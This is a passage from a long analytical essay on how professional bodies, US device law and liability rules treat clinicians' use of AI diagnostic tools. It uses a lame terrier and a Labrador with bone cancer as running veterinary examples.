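In the United States, the national guidance binds nobody directly. The AAVSB's members are the veterinary licensing bodies of 63 jurisdictions, mostly US states and Canadian provinces, and its 2025 paper suggests how they might apply their existing laws. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) plays a similar role for doctors, and delegates from its 70 member boards adopted a report on AI in spring 2024. A board can turn such advice into a rule, but it can also discipline a clinician under the rules it already has.

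The American Medical Association (AMA) has policies, including those its delegates adopted in June 2026, that commit it to lobby for certain laws and standards, but it has no power over licences. The American College of Veterinary Radiology (ACVR) and its European counterpart certify specialists, and their joint statement appears in the ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Body | Checking | Telling the client or patient | Records | Force |
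|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCVS | Scrutinise output like research | Be open about how AI uses data | Check AI-written notes by hand | Applies a binding Code |
| BVA | Vet has the final say on all output | Each practice sets its own policy | No specific recommendation | Advice to the profession |
| AAVSB | Be ready to justify agreeing or disagreeing | Written consent whenever AI contributes to a decision | Note the consent discussion and any reason for disagreeing | Advice to boards |
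| ACVR and European college | Qualified vet in the loop, ideally a radiologist for images | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Specialists' opinion |
| FSMB | Interpret the output and have a rationale for the response | Informed consent | Note the rationale for following or departing | Advice to boards |
| AMA, June 2026 | Physician oversight; software should show its evidence | Insurers should explain refusals that involve AI | Training before AI writes notes | Lobbying policy |

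The AAVSB is the strictest on disclosure. It wants the vet to explain her experience with the tool, how its makers trained it, its known weaknesses and how far a person is involved, all before AI plays any part in a decision. She should also offer an alternative without AI. The terrier's owner would therefore have to sign a form before the software analysed the radiographs. That is awkward for a practice whose X-ray system runs the software automatically. For software that transcribes the consultation, the AAVSB thinks a sign in the exam room and a chance to opt out might be enough. It sees no need for consent to routine reminder emails.

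The AAVSB treats AI like a specialist whom the vet has consulted, so a vet who disagrees with the software should write down why and discuss it with the client, as she would if she disagreed with a specialist. *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare* goes further and describes a duty to document the reasons for following AI guidance as well as for deviating from it. Taken literally, that would include every chest X-ray that both the doctor and the software classify as normal, and few radiologists have time to write a rationale for each one. A board would probably care much more about cases where the AI changed what the doctor did.

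Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected to the FSMB report within weeks. Law360 quoted him as saying that it "creates a new duty for physicians" and would make them solely liable for harm. That may overstate the federation's position, which holds doctors ultimately responsible, but to a degree that depends on how risky the tool is and how closely its work resembles the practice of medicine. His complaint better fits the AAVSB, which says that responsibility for errors falls solely on the licensee and the veterinary facility. The AMA has since made its own liability proposals, in October and November 2026.

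The bodies also differ on who is competent to check the software. The AAVSB says a general practitioner with no training in reading MRI scans should not rely on AI to diagnose from them. The radiologists' colleges go further and regard board-certified radiologists as best suited to evaluate the output of any diagnostic imaging tool. This cautious position means the software would mostly help the people who need it least. The BVA, by contrast, counts better access to care in remote areas among the benefits of AI, and a remote practice is unlikely to have a radiologist.

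The AVMA takes the same general position as the others, denying in *How Veterinarians are Using AI to Improve Care for Pets* (2025) that the tools replace a veterinarian's expertise, compassion and judgement. But when Nolen reported on the subject in the association's magazine, the AVMA had only set up a task force, which first met in September 2025 to decide what resources to produce. Petra Harms, who runs a veterinary AI consultancy, told a panel at an AVMA event that a human in the loop is not enough unless that human is "educated" and "confident".

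The BVA puts more of the work on the practice. It wants every veterinary workplace to have a policy on what staff may use AI for, what data they may enter and what they tell clients. Zenopa's *BVA Launches AI Toolkit to Tackle Client Self-Diagnosis* (2026) describes a toolkit, announced on 26 October, that gives members a model policy, a charter for the waiting room and videos about conversations in which a vet disagrees with an AI tool. Almost half of the vets in the association's survey said their workplace had no AI policy and about a third were unsure, which leaves perhaps one in five who knew of one.

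The videos may be the most useful part. About two-thirds of the vets had met clients who tried to diagnose an animal with AI. The terrier's owner might arrive with a chatbot's opinion too, and the veterinarian would have to explain why she disagreed with software she had not chosen and whose output she might see only on the owner's phone.

All this guidance assumes a clinician is there to decide. That assumption is weakening in human medicine, where Utah is running a pilot of autonomous prescribing. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that AMA delegates want autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work only at the direction of the treating physician. The delegates also asked the association to study how regulators might license such systems. In 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis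 on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

### The independent-review test in US law

US device law applies a version of this rule to software makers. Decision-support software for human patients escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Under the fourth condition, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes from the statute, the software's purpose must include enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual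 patient.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic. If it shows the patient's kidney results and the guideline behind the recommendation, the doctor can check both and may notice that the results are six months old. She has nothing to review if the program shows only the dose.

Software makers have struggled to work out how much they must disclose. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require disclosures that were virtually impossible to make, and that companies could not tell how to satisfy it without giving away proprietary information. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also present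 the relevant facts about the particular patient and point out what is unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review.

The January 2026 guidance also changed how the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions, which it had previously treated as a device automatically. Another National Law Review article explains that the agency has removed most of the earlier language, although one passage remains, perhaps by oversight. The FDA now considers time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis of a recommendation. This seems an improvement, because a full explanation is of little use to a doctor who has forty seconds to read it.

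The statute binds software makers, and the guidance only explains how the FDA interprets it. Neither requires a doctor to look at the explanation. Software can meet the statute's test by making review possible, and it is then up to the doctor's licensing board or a court to judge whether she reviewed anything. A plaintiff's lawyer might well point out that she could easily have read the explanation.

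The terrier's software would fail the first condition because it analyses images. If the same software were used on a child's wrist, it would therefore be a medical device no matter how well its output was explained. For a dog, the test matters little in practice, since the FDA cannot require premarket review of animal devices. A veterinarian therefore has neither the agency's review nor the explanation that a maker might provide to avoid that review.

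### Two good records for one terrier

In the terrier's case, the veterinarian has already examined the leg and read the radiographs herself, so she has an opinion to compare with the software's. The owner has agreed to the use of AI. The next step in adequate scrutiny depends on where the software put its mark.

Suppose first that the mark is exactly where the dog flinched. She enlarges that part of the image and takes a third view at an angle, on which she can just make out a line. She follows the recommendation and writes:

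> Lame on left foreleg since jumping off sofa yesterday. Pain on pressure 2 cm above wrist. I saw no fracture on two views. Software (name, version) marks hairline fracture of radius at the painful spot. Third view shows a faint line there. Treating as hairline fracture with a splint. Check skin in 3 days and repeat X-ray in 10. Told owner that the line is faint, that the software drew my attention to it, and that splints can cause sores. Owner agrees.

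Now suppose that the mark is halfway up the bone. The dog does not mind when she presses there. She X-rays the other foreleg for comparison and finds the same line in the same place, where a blood vessel enters the bone. She overrides the recommendation and, after the same opening, writes:

> The software (name, version) marks a hairline fracture in the middle of the radius. I disagree, because there is no pain there and the right leg shows the same line, which is a normal vessel channel. A sprain is more likely, but a fine fracture at the sore spot remains possible. The plan is rest, pain relief and a repeat X-ray in 10 days, or sooner if the leg gets worse. I told the owner about the mark and why I disagree with the software. I offered a radiologist's opinion, but the owner prefers to wait.

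Both notes contain what the RCVS's *Clinical and client records* (2026) requires of any clinical record, including the examination, test results, treatment, plans and advice to the client. The record should also show who provided the care. The software's version is worth recording because an update can change its output. Neither note has to explain how the algorithm works, because the reasons given are based on the leg and the radiographs, and another vet could check them.

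The second note would be useful even if the veterinarian was wrong. If the repeat X-ray showed a fracture, a board could see that she had considered the possibility and arranged to look again. If she had written only "AI wrong, sprain", she would have to try to remember her reasons months later. In the first case, the note "AI: fracture, splinted" would be no better, even though the treatment was right.

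She has to write the note at the time, or as soon as she reasonably can. The RCVS allows later corrections, but they must carry a date and a name and must not hide the original entry. A detailed justification that she added after the owner complained would probably do her more harm than good.

### Software that gives no reasons

Critics of the rule can fairly say that no one can scrutinise reasoning that the software does not show. The comparison with a research paper fails here because a fracture mark comes without a methods section. John Craig, whose company sells radiograph software, told the AVMA panel that the radiologists he works with dislike programs that give a yes or no answer without showing how they reached it.

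Some of the guidance is almost impossible to follow for this reason. The AAVSB tells vets to avoid AI devices that do not readily provide performance data, but adds that makers of veterinary devices do not typically report it. It also says that vets must understand a tool's training and rationale to judge whether a finding is plausible, but warns that AI devices do not disclose how they reach their results. The radiologists' colleges say that vets should not use systems that fail their transparency conditions, and that no commercial imaging product currently meets those conditions, so on a strict reading the terrier's veterinarian should not have used the software.

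The usual reply is that a clinician can check a recommendation without understanding how the AI produced it. The AAVSB compares using veterinary AI to prescribing drugs off-label, where vets weigh the likely benefit against the uncertainty. The FSMB similarly expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of the output, even from a "black box" algorithm. A doctor can look at how the tool performed in tests, whether those tests included patients like hers, and whether the output agrees with her own examination of the patient.

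A good test can still raise mostly false alarms when few patients have the disease, as Berz's mammogram example showed. In an invented example, a fracture tool detects 80% of fractures and correctly clears 95% of unbroken bones. If a fifth of the dogs have a fracture, as might be true of those that are lame and sore after a fall, about four in five of the fractures the tool marks would be real. If only 2% do, as might be true of all the dogs whose legs a practice X-rays, only about one in four would be real. A veterinarian therefore needs to know which dogs the maker tested to interpret the test results.

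Whether an AI tool suits the patient matters more in veterinary medicine than in human medicine because the patients vary so much. The AAVSB gives the example of a tool whose makers never trained it on the skulls of many breeds. It might report several diseases in an English bulldog whose skull is normal for its breed. A vet can catch that error without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as she knows what a normal bulldog skull looks like on an X-ray.

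British organisations are trying to get the missing information from makers. The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026) is a draft with 23 headings under which suppliers should describe their tools. For a diagnostic tool, they would report how many cases it detects, how many healthy animals it wrongly flags, and how common the disease was among the animals they tested. They would also list the ways the tool fails and describe what they have done to discourage automation bias, such as flagging uncertain cases. The framework also gives vets a list of warning signs, including confident single answers and a "% accurate" figure with no further detail.

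The alliance sorts tools into low, moderate and high risk and asks for more detail as the risk rises. Software that influences diagnosis counts as high risk. The RCVS leads the alliance with the company Digital Practice, and the consultation closed on 6 July, according to the RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*. The draft describes best practice, so a supplier could ignore it. But the BVA has called on the RCVS and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, the government's regulator of animal medicines, to take active charge of regulating the tools themselves.

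The reply to the objection works well for the terrier, whose veterinarian can press the leg and read the image again, though experiments are needed to show whether busy clinicians actually catch errors this way. The reply works less well where software finds something that no person can see. The AAVSB expects that some image analysis may detect abnormalities that are otherwise imperceptible. If such a tool flagged early cancer in a dog that seemed healthy, the vet would learn nothing from a second look at the scan, and a normal examination would not rule the cancer out. She could order a biopsy or another test if a suitable one existed. Otherwise she would have to rely on the maker's validation data, which she does not have for most veterinary tools.

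## The view that makers and hospitals should carry more of the liability

A clinician who must scrutinise an AI recommendation needs a way to tell if it is wrong. Sometimes she has none, because the software detected something no person can see or used records she cannot check. Sometimes her employer also requires her to use the tool. The AMA and some lawyers argue that in such cases software makers and the hospitals that choose their products should pay for more of the harm.

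### Mistakes a doctor has no chance to catch

Suppose a woman with mild chest pain arrives at an emergency department. Triage software ranks her as low priority based on her history and vital signs, and she has a heart attack after four hours in the waiting room. The doctor on duty never saw the ranking, so she could neither follow nor override it. Legal and medical experts describe this kind of error in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs.

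A hospital can find faults that no single doctor would notice. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on about 27,700 of their hospital's patients. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic had reported. A doctor on one ward would have seen only an occasional missed case and might have attributed it to bad luck. Epic has since revised the model.

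The AMA therefore wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Jesse Ehrenfeld, the association's former president, told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in 1970 that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply.

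Blame tends to fall on the physician. In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin, argue that this is because people credit doctors with almost superhuman abilities. People therefore expect doctors to know when to trust the AI and when to override it. But the more carefully doctors guard against accepting bad advice, the more likely they are to reject good advice, and vice versa. Myers compared the demand on doctors to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The article is an argument rather than an experiment. The researchers want hospitals to help doctors learn how far to rely on each tool.

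Negligence law already protects the emergency doctor, at least in theory, because she acted as a competent colleague would have. She could still spend years defending a lawsuit. If her insurer settled on her behalf, it would have to report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which US hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there.

The patient is in a worse position than the doctor, because she gets no compensation if the doctor was not negligent and nobody else is liable. Her lack of compensation is probably a better argument for extending liability to makers and hospitals than unfairness to doctors is.

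### What the AMA wants from each party

The AMA published its liability framework on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. In the second week of November, the association then called for federal and state legislation.

The AMA would protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It reasons that physicians do not control many aspects of how the product is developed and deployed, so they should not be expected to be the safeguard between the software and the patient (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Physicians would still be accountable for their own part.

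Under the AMA's October framework, developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. When a product injures a patient despite proper use, the AMA wants the manufacturer or vendor to be held responsible, not the physician through a malpractice claim. Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party promises to cover the other's losses.

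Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors that require the use of a particular AI product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result. If a hospital made every emergency doctor use the triage software, it would be responsible for the four-hour wait.

Much of this has been AMA policy since at least 2019. That year, its delegates asked for "clearly aligned liability and incentives" where AI use is mandatory, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. They also wanted developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure themselves against it. The association is now asking legislators to write such principles into law. Until they do, a plaintiff who wants to hold anyone besides the doctor liable has to rely on existing law.

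### Reaching the hospital

The simplest way to hold a hospital liable is as the doctor's employer. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If an employed doctor negligently follows a bad AI recommendation, the patient can sue the hospital as well as the doctor. But this doesn't help patients who can't prove that the doctor was negligent. It may also fail if the doctor is an independent contractor, as many US hospital doctors are.

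A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In 1960 Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college football player, broke his leg, and an emergency doctor in Charleston, Illinois, put it in a plaster cast. The cast cut off the blood supply, his toes swelled and turned dark, and surgeons later had to amputate the leg below the knee. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. It held that the jury could find that the hospital should have had enough trained nurses to notice the bad circulation and should have insisted on a second opinion.

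Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out four such duties in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). A hospital must take reasonable care to keep its facilities and equipment safe, select competent physicians, oversee the people who practise there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. The plaintiff must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem.

These duties suit AI quite well. A plaintiff could claim negligent selection or maintenance of equipment if a hospital bought a sepsis model without testing it on its own patients, gave nobody any training, or kept using the model after nurses reported missed cases. Giving a radiologist more AI-marked scans a day than she can look at properly could be called negligent supervision. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the eight-case analysis of following and overriding AI, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospital systems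 that buy and implement AI poorly.

The knowledge requirement, however, gives hospitals a reason not to audit their software. A plaintiff can use an audit to show that the hospital knew about the faults. Without an audit, the hospital can deny that it knew, although a court might hold that it should have checked.

### Reaching the maker

Under product liability law, a plaintiff can sue the maker of a defective product that injures someone. US law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For software, a design defect might be training the model on too few patients of one kind, and a warning defect might be failing to mention this.

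One difficulty for plaintiffs is that American courts have often treated software as a service or as information instead of a product, though this is changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family bring product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy.

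A maker can also rely on the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed for prescription drugs. A drug company normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, about side effects, because the doctor decides what to prescribe. An AI company that told the hospital about its model's weaknesses could claim the same protection, even if nobody passed the warning on to staff on the ward.

Regulatory approval protects only some AI makers from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have been through the FDA's full premarket approval. But most AI devices have taken the easier 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court had let state-law claims proceed over a device cleared that way.

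The defect may be the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a fracture tool detects 80% of fractures, as its maker advertises, and misses one in a child's wrist. The tool has still performed as advertised. The plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have done better or that the advertised figure was false for children. Proving either would take data that the company holds, which is one reason the AMA's demand for disclosure matters.

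A contract can also protect a maker from liability. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court case, was a wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the software developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A patient does not normally sign or see such a licence. It can still affect her claim, because a court deciding whether the company owed her a duty will look at what the company had undertaken to do. A company that undertook only to supply information can argue that the clinic, not the company, was practising medicine.

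Professional bodies make this argument easier when they insist that the clinician must decide. The AMA is in an especially difficult position because its delegates agreed in June 2026 that AI should be, in the AMA's words, "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". A software company could quote those words in its defence. The AMA can fairly answer that making the final decision on a treatment is different from controlling the data behind the recommendation, but *Sampson* suggests that a court might not make that distinction.

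### Clauses that send the bill back

A hospital may have to pay even when a patient successfully sues the maker. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from a software company whose licence requires the hospital to indemnify it against all claims arising from the software's use. If that clause is enforceable, the company can ask the hospital to reimburse it. If the patient sues the hospital instead, a liability cap may limit what the hospital can recover from the company to a year's fees, perhaps $60,000.

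Koppel and Kreda had already described such terms in the medical journal JAMA in 2009, when hospitals were buying electronic record systems. "Hold harmless" clauses left vendors almost free of liability even when their products might have contributed to a patient's injury. A large hospital chain may be able to negotiate better terms, but a two-vet practice that clicks "accept" on a radiograph service probably can't. If the veterinarian with the limping terrier is an employee, she may never have seen the contract.

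### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it cannot reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a doctor who failed to check the AI's output, contributed to the harm. The claimant must still establish a defect, and one missed fracture may not be enough. The directive also covers damage to property, so a pet owner might be able to claim for harm to an animal, but it excludes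 property used only for professional purposes.

### Who would still check?

Critics of shielding doctors from liability can argue that doctors will check the AI's output less if they no longer pay for mistakes. Supporters can argue that makers have little reason to improve their tools while doctors pay for every mistake. A hypothetical example suggests that both are right.

Suppose a fracture tool analyses a million images a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error causes $5,000 of harm. The maker could halve the error rate by spending $200,000 on better training data. Clinicians could catch half of the remaining errors by checking every image, at a cost of $10 of their time per image.

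| Precaution | Cost | Errors prevented | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker improves the tool | $200,000 | 5,000 | $25 million |
| Clinicians then check every image | $10 million | 2,500 | $12.5 million |

Both precautions are worth taking, so a sensible rule has to give each side a reason to take its own. If clinicians bear all the losses, they will check, but the maker saves $200,000 by not improving the tool, unless its customers can find out the error rate. The maker will improve the tool if it bears all the losses, but clinicians then save $10 million by not checking. One way to motivate both is to hold the clinician liable when she skips a reasonable check and the maker liable for the errors that remain.

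The AMA's proposal could work like this, because it protects only physicians who use a tool as intended. Much would depend on who defines the intended use. If a maker instructed doctors to verify every finding independently, a doctor who accepted one after a glance would lose her protection, so she would still have a reason to check. But a maker could also write instructions so demanding that no busy doctor could follow them, leaving doctors with almost no protection. If a maker instead told doctors just to act on the result, the proposal would protect careless deference. Legislators would need to define proper use by what a competent clinician could do with the information and time available.

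Doctors also have reasons besides money to check an AI's output. A doctor who is immune from lawsuits could still lose her licence, and most doctors don't want to injure patients. These incentives may be enough to make her catch a dramatic error, but too weak to make her check the four-hundredth normal X-ray of the day carefully.

### How hospitals and makers reply

Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform. They say that flaws are hard to identify because many systems are "black boxes", Bettelheim reports. Doctors make much the same argument about hospitals. It is less convincing from a large hospital, which has the patient records to test a tool and can refuse to buy it, than from a doctor who has to use whatever is installed.

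AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep evaluating generative AI devices with its current approaches. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Makers can point out that they don't control who uses a tool, on which patients or with what settings. A hospital that raises a sepsis model's alert threshold to reduce false alarms will miss more cases, and it would be odd to blame the maker for all of them. Heavy liability might also drive small companies out of the market or raise the price of tools that help patients.

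The insurance requirement would address part of this, since insurers can spread the cost of rare, large claims. It would also protect patients when a start-up loses a lawsuit and cannot pay. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. He told Tanner that this might be a sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability, particularly for semi-autonomous tools, and that Utah was considering a rule on shared liability.

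He describes a current "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. In most US states, the health care provider remains liable when an AI tool it uses harms a patient. Hospitals therefore have good reason to settle control and responsibility in the contract before they use the agents.

Veterinarians would gain less from shifting liability, because an owner's damages are usually too small to justify suing a software company. Compulsory disclosure of performance data would help the terrier's veterinarian more, because she could use it before deciding whether to splint the leg.

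## The case that AI cannot replace critical thinking and compassion

Veterinary educators argue that even a correct diagnosis is only part of a vet's work, and that software cannot do the rest. Their argument goes beyond the disputes over liability, which mostly concern incorrect AI recommendations.

Jessica McArt, a dairy vet and epidemiologist, became dean of Cornell University's veterinary college in July 2026. She wants students to use AI effectively while they develop the reasoning, judgement and problem-solving skills that it cannot replace, according to Vet Candy's trade report *Dr. Jessica McArt Is the New Dean*. Her own research includes machine learning, and the college already uses AI to record appointments and draft notes, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system that includes the college.

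McArt's reported remarks are about thinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Analytics in Veterinary Medicine* (2026), from Ross University's veterinary school, also mentions compassion, stating that "clinical judgment, compassion, and context remain essential in animal care". Magnuson owns a veterinary hospital and sits on the board of the American Animal Hospital Association, though she writes for herself in *View from the Board*. She uses AI as a "thinking partner" but holds the vet responsible for "critical thinking, medical decision making, and ethical care".

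Sophie Deleu, who chairs the Royal Dutch Veterinary Association, considers balancing animal, human and societal interests central to the profession. "You can never outsource that," she says in Utrecht University's *How Will AI Change the Veterinary Clinic?* Hans Kooistra, a professor of internal medicine at Utrecht, takes a milder position in the same piece, saying he wants to educate vets who understand both the opportunities and the risks of AI.

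Some students agree with their teachers. Jeremiah Pouncy, a veterinary student due to graduate from Cornell in 2027, built his whole system of study around AI, but in AAHA's *How veterinary students actually feel about AI* he lists clinical judgement, the physical exam and the relationship with the client as things it is not replacing. At a November meeting covered in AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026), two educators and an AI expert also urged medical schools to focus on the human skills unique to physicians.

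These statements are short, and some of the speakers benefit if people believe them. A veterinary school would struggle to recruit students if it told them that software would soon do their job, and Ross's article ends with an invitation to apply. The claim therefore needs supporting arguments. There are three, about examining the patient, weighing values and caring, and any one of them could fail even if the others hold.

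### Noticing what nobody entered

A dog cannot say where it hurts, and its owner forgets things or leaves them out, so someone has to examine the dog by hand and question the owner. AI can reason only from what a person has noticed and entered. If this is true, the quality of an AI diagnosis is limited by how well the clinician collected the facts.

Chida (2026), who directs the internal medicine residency at Johns Hopkins Hospital, makes the case from a physician's perspective in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*. As a medical student, she saw a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and concluded that it was irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, but he noticed the woman looking at the floor and asked what was on her mind. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer. He and the woman talked for fifteen minutes about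 her fears and her future screening. Chida concludes that great physicians "define the input", because curiosity about the patient leads them to information that nobody had recorded.

Her story supports the argument about compassion more than the one about diagnosis. The supervisor still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation, so the student had probably been right. Software can routinely ask every patient about cancer in the family, and that question might also have revealed the sister's cancer, but it would have been much less likely to reveal how frightened the woman was.

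A veterinary scribe shows the problem of missing input more directly. Yannick Bloem, who runs the software company CoVet, told Utrecht University that vets have to say aloud what they are doing and observing, or his company's assistant can't register it. If a vet feels a dog stiffen as she moves its hip but doesn't mention it, the software doesn't receive that information.

But these premises are partly predictions about technology, and the one about questioning owners is already out of date. Mark Huis in 't Veld, a vet with two clinics in Utrecht, uses an AI assistant that answers clients on WhatsApp, asks follow-up questions and refers emergencies. Its developers had set it up to treat a wound that won't stop bleeding as an emergency, and it did the same when a client reported blood in her dog's stool. They have since changed it to ask more questions first. Although the mistake supports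 the educators' case, the correction weakens it, because every clinic that uses the assistant can benefit, whereas a receptionist who learns the same lesson takes it with her when she leaves.

Chida writes that AI "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist". But a program that chooses its next question already decides this in a simple way, and a camera in the consulting room could record a lowered gaze or an uneven step that nobody typed in.

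The need for someone to do the hands-on work will probably last longer. Santi (2026), a vet who founded a client-communication company, expects this work to stay while the rest of the job changes quickly. But it does not have to be a vet who does it. Khuly, in *'How' (not 'will') AI replaces veterinarians*, imagines urgent-care practices run by qualified veterinary technicians with AI tools. She thinks most technicians could not match an average vet today, even with every tool available, but she is unsure whether that will still be true in ten years.

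This argument would be much weaker if AI diagnosed perfectly, because somebody or something would already have collected the facts needed for the diagnosis. But choosing a treatment would still require facts about the patient, including some that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### An old Labrador with bone cancer

Suppose a twelve-year-old Labrador is lame in one front leg. Software examines the radiographs and biopsy and correctly diagnoses bone cancer. It forecasts that dogs like him live about ten months with amputation and chemotherapy, four or five with amputation alone, and perhaps two on painkillers. It recommends amputation and chemotherapy. The amputation alone would cost $5,000, and his owner, who is retired, can find $600. (All these figures are invented.)

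The diagnosis shows that rest will not help, that the pain will get worse, and that the owner should not borrow money in the hope of a cure. But she and the vet still have to decide what to do.

| Question | What the diagnosis settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Would amputation help him? | It would remove the painful bone but probably not cure the cancer | Whether his arthritic hips could cope with three legs |
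| Is the extra time worth it? | Roughly how much time each treatment would give him | Whether he would enjoy those months, after weeks of recovery |
| Can the owner afford it? | Which treatments need a price | Whether a charity or a cheaper surgeon could help, and what she would have to give up |
| Would painkillers be enough? | That they will eventually fail | How much pain he is in tonight, and whether she can lift him |
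| When should the vet put him to sleep? | That the time will probably come within months | Whether it should be today, after another good week, or when he stops eating |

A good vet could answer some of the open questions in twenty minutes by feeling his hips and asking the owner how he sleeps. The other questions have no answers that the vet could look up.

Vets often face such choices. In a British study of more than 29,000 dogs, 89% died by euthanasia, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia*. Better medicine has made these choices harder. *Patients' interests first, but …* describes how pets can now have chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Vets and owners therefore have to ask more often whether an available treatment is right for the animal.

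*Veterinary ethics and companion animal euthanasia* quotes the British Veterinary Association's three categories of euthanasia. Euthanasia is "absolutely justified" if it is the only option for the animal's welfare, "contextually justified" if treatment exists but may not be best in the circumstances, and "non-justified" if the owner refuses alternatives such as rehoming. The Labrador's case could fall into any of these categories with the same diagnosis. Euthanising him today is probably contextually justified. If the weakened bone breaks next month and nobody can pay for surgery, euthanasia may be the only humane option. If a charity offers to pay for treatment that would give him several good months, and the owner refuses because she wants a puppy, many vets would call it non-justified.

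The vet also has to decide whether her first obligation is to the owner or the animal, which the philosopher Bernard Rollin called the fundamental question of veterinary ethics. *Speaking Up* sets out his two models. A vet who works like a garage mechanic lets the owner choose between repair and scrap, while one who works like a paediatrician puts the patient first and raises her concerns with the owner. The software's makers have to answer the same question. If they rank treatments by survival time alone, amputation and chemotherapy will always come first, even if the owner can't afford them or the dog would get little enjoyment from the extra months.

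The physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a similar argument about human patients in a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, which UVA Research News summarises in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that a patient's care cannot be reduced to a "correct" answer, because somebody has to choose which risks that patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several diseases, difficult circumstances or different goals, so "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", they write.

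This argument would hold even if AI diagnosed perfectly, because no biopsy can show how much of her savings a retired woman should spend on four more months of her dog's life. But it doesn't follow that a vet has to help her weigh the options. She could go through them with a chatbot, which might explain them more patiently than the vet. Software could also ask her every evening about the items on a standard quality-of-life scale, which include pain, appetite, mobility and whether the good days outnumber the bad. In *Factors Influencing Decision-Making in Companion Animal Euthanasia*, Kiss, Möller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 228 owners who had made or shared in a euthanasia decision and found that owners often relied on their own observations and their bond with the pet instead of tools like this scale. A daily record might help an owner who can't bear to see that her dog is getting worse.

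Vets also disagree among themselves. Danış and Yaşar (2026), in *Clinical Veterinarian Perspectives on Euthanasia for Pets*, gave 374 vets in Türkiye fourteen short cases. In one, an owner asks for euthanasia to end the suffering of an animal whose disease is treatable but too expensive to treat. Vets without pets were more willing to agree than vets with pets, and the answers also varied with experience. Vets were more willing to agree for a small mammal than for a cat or dog. Turkish law does not expressly list cost as a ground for euthanasia.

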